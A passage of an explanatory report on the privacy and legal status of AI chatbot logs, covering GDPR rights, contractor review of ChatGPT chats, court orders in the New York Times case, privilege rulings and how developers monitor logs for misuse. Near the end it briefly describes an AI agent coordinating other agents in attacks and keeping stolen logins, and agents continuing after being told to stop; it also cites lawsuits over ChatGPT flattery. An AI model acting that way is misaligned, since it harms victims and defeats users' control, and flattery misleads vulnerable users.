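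Moerel and Storm point out that the EU's privacy regulators solved the same problem for social networks in 2009. The regulators decided that the networks were controllers because they provided the means of processing the data, although the networks had argued that users were responsible for whatever they posted. A European task force on ChatGPT reached a similar conclusion in May 2024. It said that a company offering a chatbot to the public should assume that people will eventually type in personal data, and can't use a clause in its terms to make them responsible.

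The critics have the better argument about consumer chatbots, and OpenAI already accepts that it is the controller for them. Hamburg's approach makes more sense for the housing charity, which chose to use a chatbot, wrote its instructions and knows who its tenants are. But the charity can only hand over what it can get from the developer, which may hold classifier scores the charity has never seen.

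### Access

People in the EU can demand a copy of their data from the controller, which must also explain what it uses the data for, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it.

This right probably covers more than the download button provides. In 2017 the EU's top court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data because they were about the candidate's performance. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score for a user's chat seems to be the user's personal data. The developer could still withhold details that would reveal trade secrets or help people evade the classifier. A deployer's hidden instructions are usually not about any particular user, so the right probably doesn't cover them, although the tenant might need them to find out why the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline.

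Americans' rights vary by state. King and colleagues counted 19 states that had passed consumer privacy laws after California's, and OpenAI's US policy promises statutory rights only "depending on where you live". In practice OpenAI lets anyone ask. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives worldwide figures for 2024:

| Request | Received | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1,633,986 | 534 |
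| Deletion | 751,976 | 12,728 |
| Correction | 76,626 | 1,066 |

OpenAI refused fewer than one access request in 3,000 and about one deletion request in 59, for reasons such as being unable to verify the account. It answered in less than 72 hours on average. But it counts requests it met only "in part" as completed, so the figures don't show how often people got everything they asked for.

### Deletion

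Under the GDPR, people can have their data erased when the controller no longer needs it, when they withdraw the consent the controller relied on to use it, or when they successfully object to its use. A controller may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. Erasing a chat log doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but a copy of a chat with the name removed is not necessarily anonymous. If the chat describes a rare illness, a small town and a job at the only school there, a neighbour could work out who wrote it. King and colleagues consider it debatable whether chats can ever be fully anonymised.

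If a copy is still personal data, the user keeps the right to have it erased, but OpenAI may no longer be able to find it after cutting the link to the account. In that case, the GDPR excuses OpenAI from erasing the copy unless the user can supply something that identifies it, such as a distinctive sentence from the chat, which few people will remember. A user who wants deletion to work should therefore turn off training before the conversation, since doing so afterwards may be too late.

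California's deletion right covers information that a business collected from the consumer, with exceptions for security and some internal uses. Consumers there can't sue over most violations of the privacy law and have to rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to enforce it, whereas Europeans can both complain to a regulator and go to court.

### Portability

The right to portability lets a European user take their data to another company in a machine-readable format. It covers data the user provided, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Prompts clearly qualify, because OpenAI processes them under its contract with the user to answer them.

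The right less clearly covers the model's replies, since the user didn't write them, but OpenAI includes them in its exports anyway. The EU's regulators have said that the right doesn't extend to what a company infers or derives from someone's data. Users might therefore be unable to take a chatbot's memory summary about them to a competitor, although it would be one of the most useful things to bring. The right also doesn't require the new company to accept the exported file or do anything useful with it.

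### Objection

Companies in Europe need a legal basis for each use of personal data. For training, OpenAI relies on the basis called "legitimate interests". To use it, a company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Wheeler found that Anthropic relies on a legitimate interest in making sure that AI "has a positive impact on society". King and colleagues are sceptical of such broad claims, because a company can't justify serious intrusions on privacy just by building a business that depends on them.

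A company that doesn't have to ask people first must give them a right to object. If someone objects, the company must stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that override theirs. Users can make most objections through the training switch, so few will need to write a formal one.

An objection to misuse monitoring would probably fail. OpenAI relies partly on legitimate interests for this monitoring too, but preventing fraud and protecting other people are much more compelling reasons than improving the next model. Users also can't object to processing that the contract requires, such as processing a question to answer it.

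California has no equivalent. According to King and colleagues, its law lets people see, delete and correct their data, stop its sale or sharing, limit the use of sensitive information, and exercise these rights without being treated worse for it. None of these is a general right to refuse training. The right to limit the use of sensitive information doesn't apply when a company collects it without intending to infer characteristics about the consumer. OpenAI says it doesn't use sensitive data for that purpose.

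### People who never agreed to anything

The man who told a chatbot about his headaches also told it that his wife was worried about her mother's diagnosis. Neither woman has accepted any terms. The household exemption means he doesn't have to answer requests from them about what he wrote. The developer isn't exempt, so either woman could in principle ask it for access to the information about her or for its erasure.

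The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, but not when this would take disproportionate effort. A developer would argue that this exception covers contacting everyone mentioned in billions of chats, so the women wouldn't know it had data about them. If they asked for the data anyway, the developer would have to find it. Logs are filed under the account of the person who wrote them, and a husband may have typed only "my wife". A search for a woman's name could miss her husband's chat and return strangers' chats about someone else with the same name.

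Even a successful search would put the couple's interests in conflict. Sending the wife a copy would reveal fears her husband had chosen not to share with her, and under the GDPR, one person's right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. Erasing the passage would remove part of his record of his medical worries.

The mother's diagnosis is health data, which the GDPR prohibits companies from using unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Her son-in-law can't consent for her. Developers can hardly avoid receiving such information, but keeping it for years and training on it are much harder to justify than using it once to answer his question.

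When a user uploads their address book, OpenAI relies partly on its contract with that user to process other people's details. The first legal basis it lists is that it needs the data to perform the contract, and it also claims a legitimate interest in helping users connect. The people in the address book have no contract with OpenAI, and if one of them later joins, OpenAI notifies the user who uploaded their details.

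The channels that companies offer to outsiders mostly deal with matters other than finding someone else's chats. OpenAI lets people ask it to correct or remove false statements about them in ChatGPT's replies, and will consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use Claude. Neither would easily help the wife find her husband's chat.

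California law gives her even less. Its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and all the developer's information about her came from her husband.

Rules about what developers may do with every log would help such people more than rights they have to exercise themselves. For example, a rule could require developers to remove names and health details before training. This would protect the mother only partly, because her diagnosis would remain in the original log, but it would protect her even if she didn't know the log existed. Of the developers whose policies King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft committed to removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, before training on chats.

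### Whether accepting the terms counts as consent

In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts. The reviewers checked for faults such as flattering users or pretending to be human, and sometimes read whole conversations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that the project was separate from the teams that look for threats of harm, so safety reasons can't justify it.

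Reviewers didn't see usernames, and OpenAI runs chats through a program that removes personal information. But Constantin (2026) reports, in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, that OpenAI itself warns that the program can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when a chat has little context. Above each prompt, reviewers could also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, sometimes including what they had used it for before and roughly where they lived, so a reviewer assessing an answer about pasta might learn that the person had previously asked about divorce.

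According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users filed a proposed class action later that month, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were. They claim that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

OpenAI says on its help page that authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may read chats to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters. They may also read them to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. King and colleagues had already found in 2025 that OpenAI's documents discussed human review.

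But users have to find that page. According to Constantin, when Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told people about the reviewers, OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the story came out. OpenAI's privacy policies list many kinds of service provider, from web hosts to payment processors, but don't mention people who rate conversations. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their chats. This is one person's impression, but it fits the long-standing finding, cited by King and colleagues, that people rarely read privacy policies.

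OpenAI has made the consent argument in a different case. A ChatGPT user is suing the company in federal court in California, claiming that it disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. According to Digital Trends' *Bombshell OpenAI lawsuit claims your ChatGPT convos were shared with Google*, the suit alleges that tracking tools such as Meta Pixel and Google Analytics passed on queries, email addresses and user IDs. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that her claims fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which told users that it might disclose their prompts to third parties. In making this defence, OpenAI does not admit that it sent her prompts to anyone. According to Futurism's *Privacy Who?*, a similar complaint against the AI search company Perplexity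 was voluntarily dismissed, so it left no ruling to follow.

A 2024 ruling against Google may make the defence harder. Chrome users complained that Google collected their data even though they hadn't turned on a feature linking the browser to their Google accounts. Google pointed to its general privacy policy, but a separate notice about Chrome had said the browser wouldn't send Google personal information unless users turned the feature on. A federal appeals court, whose rulings bind the court hearing the OpenAI case, held that the judge should have asked what a reasonable user would have understood from the two documents together.

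OpenAI says on its help page that it doesn't share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, but its US privacy policy allows it to share "limited information" with marketing partners, partly through cookies. A reasonable user could read both and conclude that their prompts were safe. Judged by what such a user would understand, OpenAI has a stronger case about the contractors, whose role its help page at least describes, than about the trackers.

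Consent under the EU's GDPR has to be specific, informed and freely given, and clicking "accept" on long terms would rarely qualify. OpenAI avoids this problem by relying on legitimate interests for training, but it still has to disclose to users who will receive their data. In September 2025 the EU's top court ruled on a case in which an EU body had given the accountancy firm Deloitte coded comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, and doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify anyone. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore can't avoid this duty on the grounds that reviewers don't know who wrote a chat. The ruling concerned a separate law for EU institutions, but that law's wording closely follows the GDPR's, so the argument is strong.

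Consent would mean more if companies asked for it just before a reviewer first saw a person's chat. ChatGPT could ask then whether someone outside OpenAI may read the chat, and whether they may also see the memory summary. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have the relevant setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. If that is the setting Anthropic turned on by default in 2025, many of those users may never have thought about reviewers either.

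### Bills on chatbot privacy

American legislators have paid more attention to whether chatbots are safe than to what happens to the logs. The privacy lawyer Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that dozens of state bills deal with chatbot safety and far fewer with privacy. The federal proposals also focus on safety. The GUARD Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors, and the SAFE Bots Act in the House also aims to protect adolescents. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

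The most relevant text for logs is a model law that states could adopt. The Consumer Federation of America published the People-First Chatbot Bill in 2026 with the support of dozens of civil society groups. It addresses:

- the use of personal data for purposes beyond the conversation
- users' access to their own logs
- advertising based on what a chatbot has inferred about someone
- classifying a user's personality or behaviour when they haven't asked for it
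- the sale or sharing of logs, including with governments

The case for such a law is that neither contracts nor existing statutes give most Americans much say. They can't negotiate the terms, the default favours the developer, and few will read six documents to find the setting. King and colleagues want legislators to require opt-in consent for training and to bar companies from enrolling children by default. Anthropic's history suggests this would be workable, because the company built leading models for years while training on consumer chats only in limited cases.

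Developers can reply that Anthropic gave up the opt-in approach, and that it said the extra data would make its models better at coding and reasoning and its classifiers less likely to flag harmless chats. Opt-in would probably leave far fewer chats to train on, because most people keep the default setting. The users who opted in might also differ from everyone else, so models trained on their chats could serve other people worse.

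Zweifel-Keegan describes a more general tension between privacy and usefulness. Language models don't remember earlier conversations by themselves, so app makers store details and feed them back to the model. People like the result, and a strict limit on storing or reusing personal data could take away a feature that many of them chose. But a law could let an app remember a user's allergies in order to suggest recipes, which is part of the service, and still restrict using the same fact to sell advertising.

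A bill that restricted all uses of logs beyond the conversation itself would need an exception for misuse monitoring, and a loosely written exception could let a company call almost any analysis of its logs a safety measure. Project Lily could be one test of the wording. Making a chatbot less flattering might protect vulnerable users (several lawsuits claim that flattery by an older ChatGPT model contributed to suicides), but it also makes the product more pleasant to use.

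Legislators would also have to decide what counts as the log. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a law covering only "inputs" and "outputs" could miss the hidden steps in between, when a chatbot looks up stored facts about the user and adds them to the prompt. A company could then delete a conversation about a miscarriage at the user's request but keep a note from it that the user had recently been pregnant.

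## When courts and police can demand the logs

OpenAI normally erases chats soon after users delete them. But for more than four months in 2025, a court order made it keep nearly all the chats that consumers deleted. The order came from a lawsuit in which those consumers were not involved.

### Keeping what users deleted

The New York Times, several other newspapers and a proposed class of authors are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York, alleging that it trained its models on their work without permission. The newspapers also say that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles, and they want the logs to find out how often.

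On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to set aside all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws gave them a right to erase, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Wang thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

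One concern was that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might tend to delete those chats, so the remaining logs would understate the copying. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, called this a "permissible inference" and left the order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is plausible for some users, but the order applied equally to someone who had deleted a chat about his headaches so that his wife wouldn't see it.

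Some users tried to intervene in the lawsuit to protect their chats. Wang refused because they weren't parties to it, TechRound reports, although only people who aren't parties need to intervene. OpenAI said the order didn't affect companies with zero data retention, since it had no logs of theirs to keep.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended the general duty as of September 26. OpenAI still has to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, so a chat that an American deleted in July 2025 may still exist. The company also has to preserve data linked to more than 90 website domains that the newspapers had flagged.

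### Twenty million chats

The newspapers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had never deleted. OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage and can't search their text without unpacking them, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the newspapers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number. Wang put the total at tens of billions of chats, so the sample is at most 0.2% of them. The chats in the sample date from December 2022 to November 2024, and none came from business, education or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

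The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search the sample for the newspapers' text and produce only the chats that matched. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would be relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For everything else, OpenAI offered statistics from classifiers.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that the other chats were relevant too, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the newspapers' work. That defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. She thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details, and a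 protective order. Under that order only the newspapers' lawyers and experts may see the chats, and they can't disclose them or use them commercially.

In its objection of December 2025, OpenAI argued that removing names, contact details and numeric identifiers still leaves private content, such as a user's medical details or immigration status. It pointed out that when AOL published the searches of 650,000 unnamed users in 2006, New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had let the Times withhold its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models. Its best precedent was a 2010 appeals court ruling that a judge was wrong to order the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting the order to relevant calls.

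Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He held that the wiretap case was different because ChatGPT users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. He also held that judges need not order the least burdensome form of disclosure, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

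Stein added that nobody disputed OpenAI's legal ownership of the logs, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Yet OpenAI had told him that the conversations "belong to non-parties". Both can be true if OpenAI owns the stored files while users keep an interest in what the files reveal. Ownership probably made little difference to the result, because the federal rules require a party to a lawsuit to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control".

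Commentators disagree about how much harm the order does. Ryan Kriger, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that he couldn't imagine the newspapers' lawyers trying to re-identify anyone (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025). *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that anonymising the logs won't keep them private. Kriger is probably right about the lawyers, but a user may mind a stranger reading about their divorce even if the stranger never learns their name. OpenAI is poorly placed to make that objection because its own contractors read chats to rate the replies. Its argument about relevance was stronger, because it had offered a way to find the copied articles without opening millions of other conversations.

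### The orders that followed

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs in addition to the 20 million chats, all from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs should show more clearly how much the model copied without the filter.

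Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's replies for their work. The newspapers say an OpenAI engineer testified that the company had already collected about 78 million anonymised chats before the Times sued, according to Sizov's Ukrainian article *OpenAI приховував докази* (2026). They also allege that the 20 million chats they received were too heavily redacted to use. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

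If the newspapers are right about the 78 million chats, OpenAI's claim that collecting and anonymising logs would be a heavy burden looks much weaker. The allegation about redactions raises a different problem, because the more thoroughly a company removes private content, the less the other side can learn from the logs, and the company has an interest in the outcome.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November the main copyright claims were awaiting a ruling that could settle them without a trial. Other developers face similar demands. In a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to produce a sample of 5 million records of prompts and replies.

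### How police and opponents get a chat

For the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) reviewed public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. The real number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect.

In the United States there are three main legal tools for getting a chat. Police can search with a warrant, which a judge grants if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that a prosecutor or lawyer can often issue without asking a judge first, though the recipient can ask a judge to cancel it. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to give the other relevant evidence. The right tool depends on who has the chat:

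| Who has the chat | How police can get it | How an opponent in a lawsuit can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The user, on a phone or computer | Consent or a warrant | Discovery from the user |
| The developer | Normally a warrant for the text, but a subpoena for basic account details | Discovery if the developer is a party; otherwise a subpoena, which the developer may resist |
| The user's employer | Consent, a subpoena or a warrant | Discovery or a subpoena |

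Police can often get the logs most easily from the user's own device. Police in Missouri suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park, and he let them search his phone. They found that he had described the damage to ChatGPT on the night it happened and asked whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. He could have refused the search unless the police had a warrant, but Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that most people consent. The police did not need to ask OpenAI for the logs, so its policies made no difference.

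People who sue also expose themselves to discovery. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, saying their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations on the public record, including one where he asked what his father had meant by a remark about the settlement he might win. His lawyers say the logs did not affect how the case ended.

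Deleting evidence after a lawsuit begins can make matters worse. In Michigan, a tyre company sued a former salesman for taking its customers to a rival. His lawyer offered to have his devices searched, and the company found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees, calling his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information.

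Developers still receive few demands for logs, but the number is growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. The order for 20 million chats in the newspapers' case exposed far more conversations, though without names. Developers also report some users to the police without being asked. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to murder his ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

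### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, mainly to protect messages that people leave with communications and computing companies. It forbids companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of those messages, with exceptions such as when the customer consents or an emergency threatens someone's life. It also sets rules for government demands, and its text lets police obtain some messages without a warrant. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and large email providers generally insist on one.

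The Act has no exception for subpoenas in civil lawsuits. Someone suing a Gmail user therefore has to get the emails from that user rather than from Google. Chatbot users would gain a lot if the same rule applied to them, but it isn't clear that it does.

The Act's rules for email are written for companies that carry messages from one person to another. When a user asks ChatGPT about a rash, the message isn't meant for another person. OpenAI could count as the recipient, and the Act lets a recipient consent to a message's disclosure.

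Users could reasonably reply that the Act also covers a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot that answers prompts and keeps a history reasonably fits that description. But this protection applies only if the company isn't authorised to access the contents for purposes other than storage and processing. Consumer terms that let a developer train on chats or use them to choose advertisements may fail that condition. If so, users with business accounts would have more protection than users with free ones. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act didn't protect messages held by Snap and Meta, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision.

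OpenAI has used the Act inconsistently. In November 2025, it told Wang that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The Act is a large part of the reason courts wouldn't, yet OpenAI didn't cite it in its objection to Stein the next month. According to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI did cite the Act, without success, when it asked a court to seal the chats of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter in Canada.

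Even if the Act covers chatbots, it wouldn't stop police with a warrant from getting the logs, or protect a chat stored on the user's own phone. It also wouldn't stop an employer from disclosing the copies it keeps of its staff's chats, because the ban on disclosure applies only to companies that serve the public.

### Whether a chat can be privileged

Some communications are privileged, which means a court normally can't force anyone to reveal them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2026 American courts began to decide whether either rule covers conversations with AI, and they disagreed.

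The case that went against protection was one in New York, in which prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, Heppner had used Claude to work out a possible defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations when they searched his home.

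In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the defendant's conversations with Claude. He wrote that Claude isn't a lawyer and that this alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. The conversations also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might have counted as their agent, like an outside expert they had hired. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because the documents weren't prepared at the lawyers' request and didn't reflect their strategy.

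Rakoff's point about confidentiality has the widest consequences, but it's open to doubt. The policy he cited dates from February 2025, before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default. Email providers also reserve the right to disclose messages when the law requires it, yet clients don't normally lose privilege by writing to their lawyers through Gmail. Rakoff supported his view with Stein's ruling in the newspapers' copyright case, which concerned the chats of unnamed users. He concluded from it that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclose to an AI company, so the ruling helped prosecutors to read the defendant's chats.

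That same month a magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, the employer demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the demand. He reasoned that a litigant loses work-product protection by sharing material with an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and that chatbots are "tools, not persons", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). In a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he warned that under the opposite rule almost nobody who drafts with modern software would keep the protection.

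Two state courts sided with Warner in June 2026. A Texas business court read the ChatGPT conversations that a car company had withheld and ruled that they were protected. Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* notes that the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", which the court considered broader than a standard requiring a lawyer's direction. The next day a New York judge cancelled a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, according to Jones Walker.

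Differences between the cases help reconcile the rulings. Warner had no lawyer and had to prepare her own case, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without their instructions. Heppner's case was also criminal, while Warner's was civil, and the federal rule for civil cases expressly protects documents that a party prepares. According to National Law Review, the result in *Heppner* depended on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and changing either could change the result. A defendant whose lawyer asks them to use a business account would have a much better argument.

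Both rules don't help most users, because they protect only legal advice and preparation for lawsuits, not chats about headaches or a failing marriage. A patient who told a therapist the same things would usually be protected, because American courts recognise a separate privilege for therapy.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2025 that the law should give conversations with AI "the same level of protection" as conversations with doctors and lawyers. He said society protects those conversations because it benefits when people speak freely in them. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) traces the argument to a post on OpenAI's website.

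The best case for the idea concerns people who can't afford a professional. A tenant facing eviction can tell a lawyer the weak points of her case in confidence, but if she asks a chatbot instead, her landlord may be able to use what she writes as evidence. Fear of disclosure could also keep people from asking for help. Some American lawyers warn clients not to treat chatbots as trusted confidants, and their warnings became more urgent after *Heppner*, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026).

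The legal scholar Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, objects that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". Lawyers and doctors owe duties to their clients and patients, and a professional body can punish them for breaching those duties, but a chatbot has no such duties. This is a good reason not to extend the existing privileges to chatbot conversations automatically, but a legislature could impose similar duties on the developer.

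Privilege normally depends on confidentiality, and people wouldn't expect a therapist to let contractors rate the transcripts of their sessions. A law could limit privilege for AI chats to those that the developer doesn't train on and that reviewers can open only to prevent serious harm. Developers would then have to choose between using people's chats and offering them this protection.

A privilege that protects users' secrets could also shield developers from scrutiny. In the newspapers' case, OpenAI would have had strong grounds for refusing to produce the 20 million chats, since nobody could ask all those users to waive their rights. A family suing over a suicide might have their relative's chats, but they would struggle to get other users' chats, which could show that the company had seen the same failure many times before.

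A carefully drafted law could reduce this problem by giving the privilege to the user rather than the developer, as the law does for patients now. Courts could still order de-identified samples when the developer's own conduct is in question, and an independent expert, rather than the other side's lawyers, could read the chats. The law would also need exceptions for planned crimes and threats to life, like those that apply to conversations with lawyers and therapists.

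Even a broad privilege would leave some users' chats unprotected. Patients who sue over their mental health generally can't withhold relevant therapy records, so R.K.C. might have had to hand over many of his chats anyway. Courts would also have to decide which chats qualify. Schaefer could have said that he was seeking legal advice when he asked whether anyone could know it was him. Protecting every conversation would avoid that argument, but it would also make a great deal of ordinary evidence unavailable.

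### Retention and custody

Until legislators agree on a privilege, what courts can obtain depends heavily on what companies keep. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI's privacy problem might never have arisen if the company had collected less data and deleted it sooner. Three years after a conversation, Anthropic will normally no longer have the chat unless the user allowed training. Most people who leave the training setting on probably don't realise that it also affects what an opponent in a future lawsuit could obtain.

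Demands for logs go to whoever stores them. If a housing charity and the developer of its AI both store a tenant's chat, her landlord's lawyers can demand it from either, and the charity may have neither the money nor the motive to resist. If only the charity kept a copy, the developer would be spared such demands, but the charity would have to answer them all.

Short retention can also hurt users. The tenant may need the log to prove that the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline, and an employee may need it to show that a manager had seen a complaint. A company that expects to be sued also has a reason to prefer short retention. To prevent abuse, American law requires companies to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but this doesn't restore logs they deleted earlier.

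A promise to keep no logs is safer than a promise to delete them, but a court may still be able to override it. In 2007 a California court ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file sharers, to start saving records of its users' activity that its servers had until then held only briefly in memory. TorrentSpy had told its users that it wouldn't collect such information without their consent.

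## How developers monitor logs for misuse

A company that keeps no logs has nothing to hand to a court, but it also can't search logs for signs that someone is preparing a cyberattack. Developers think being unable to search is a growing problem, because people can do more damage by misusing stronger models. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its strongest models for this reason. Many business customers objected, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to offer systems in which the customer stores the logs and the developer's software searches them.

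### From a score to a ban

Monitoring begins while the model is answering. Safety classifiers score the prompt and the reply, and a high enough score can stop the reply. ChatGPT's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). OpenAI also checks uploads against lists of known child abuse material and sends chats showing acute distress to models it expects to handle them better.

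Software then links the exchange to others from the same account, and sometimes to those from other accounts that seem to belong to the same operation. It raises a flag if one exchange scores very high or if several together form a worrying pattern. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

After software flags a chat, someone usually reads it to check whether the software was right. The reviewer may clear it quickly, for example if a nurse was asking about lethal doses for work, or may have to read more of the account's history before deciding. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that even as the software improves, human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

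If the reviewer confirms the misuse, the developer can warn the user, limit what the account can do, or close it. In a few cases it also tells someone outside the company, such as a parent or the police.

### Why a single chat may look harmless

Thieves sometimes steal the access key that a company uses to send requests to a model. Each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so the developer has to compare the requests with how the company normally uses the model.

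Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters another example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from the company's own engineers, but the two together might point to an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

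An AI agent working on a long task can go beyond its instructions even when the user has done nothing wrong, for instance by carrying on after the user has told it to stop. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this as a further reason to look at interactions together. The company adds that context helps to tell legitimate work from misuse. A question about breaking into a server is less alarming if it follows ten conversations about a computer security course.

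A system can't compare conversations unless it keeps some information about the earlier ones, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia notes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Under the older form of zero data retention, software checks each exchange separately and the developer then discards the text. Anthropic keeps the classifier results from these exchanges, and may also keep the text if needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

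### Ten thousand false alarms

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10 million chats, 100 of which involve serious misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other chats.

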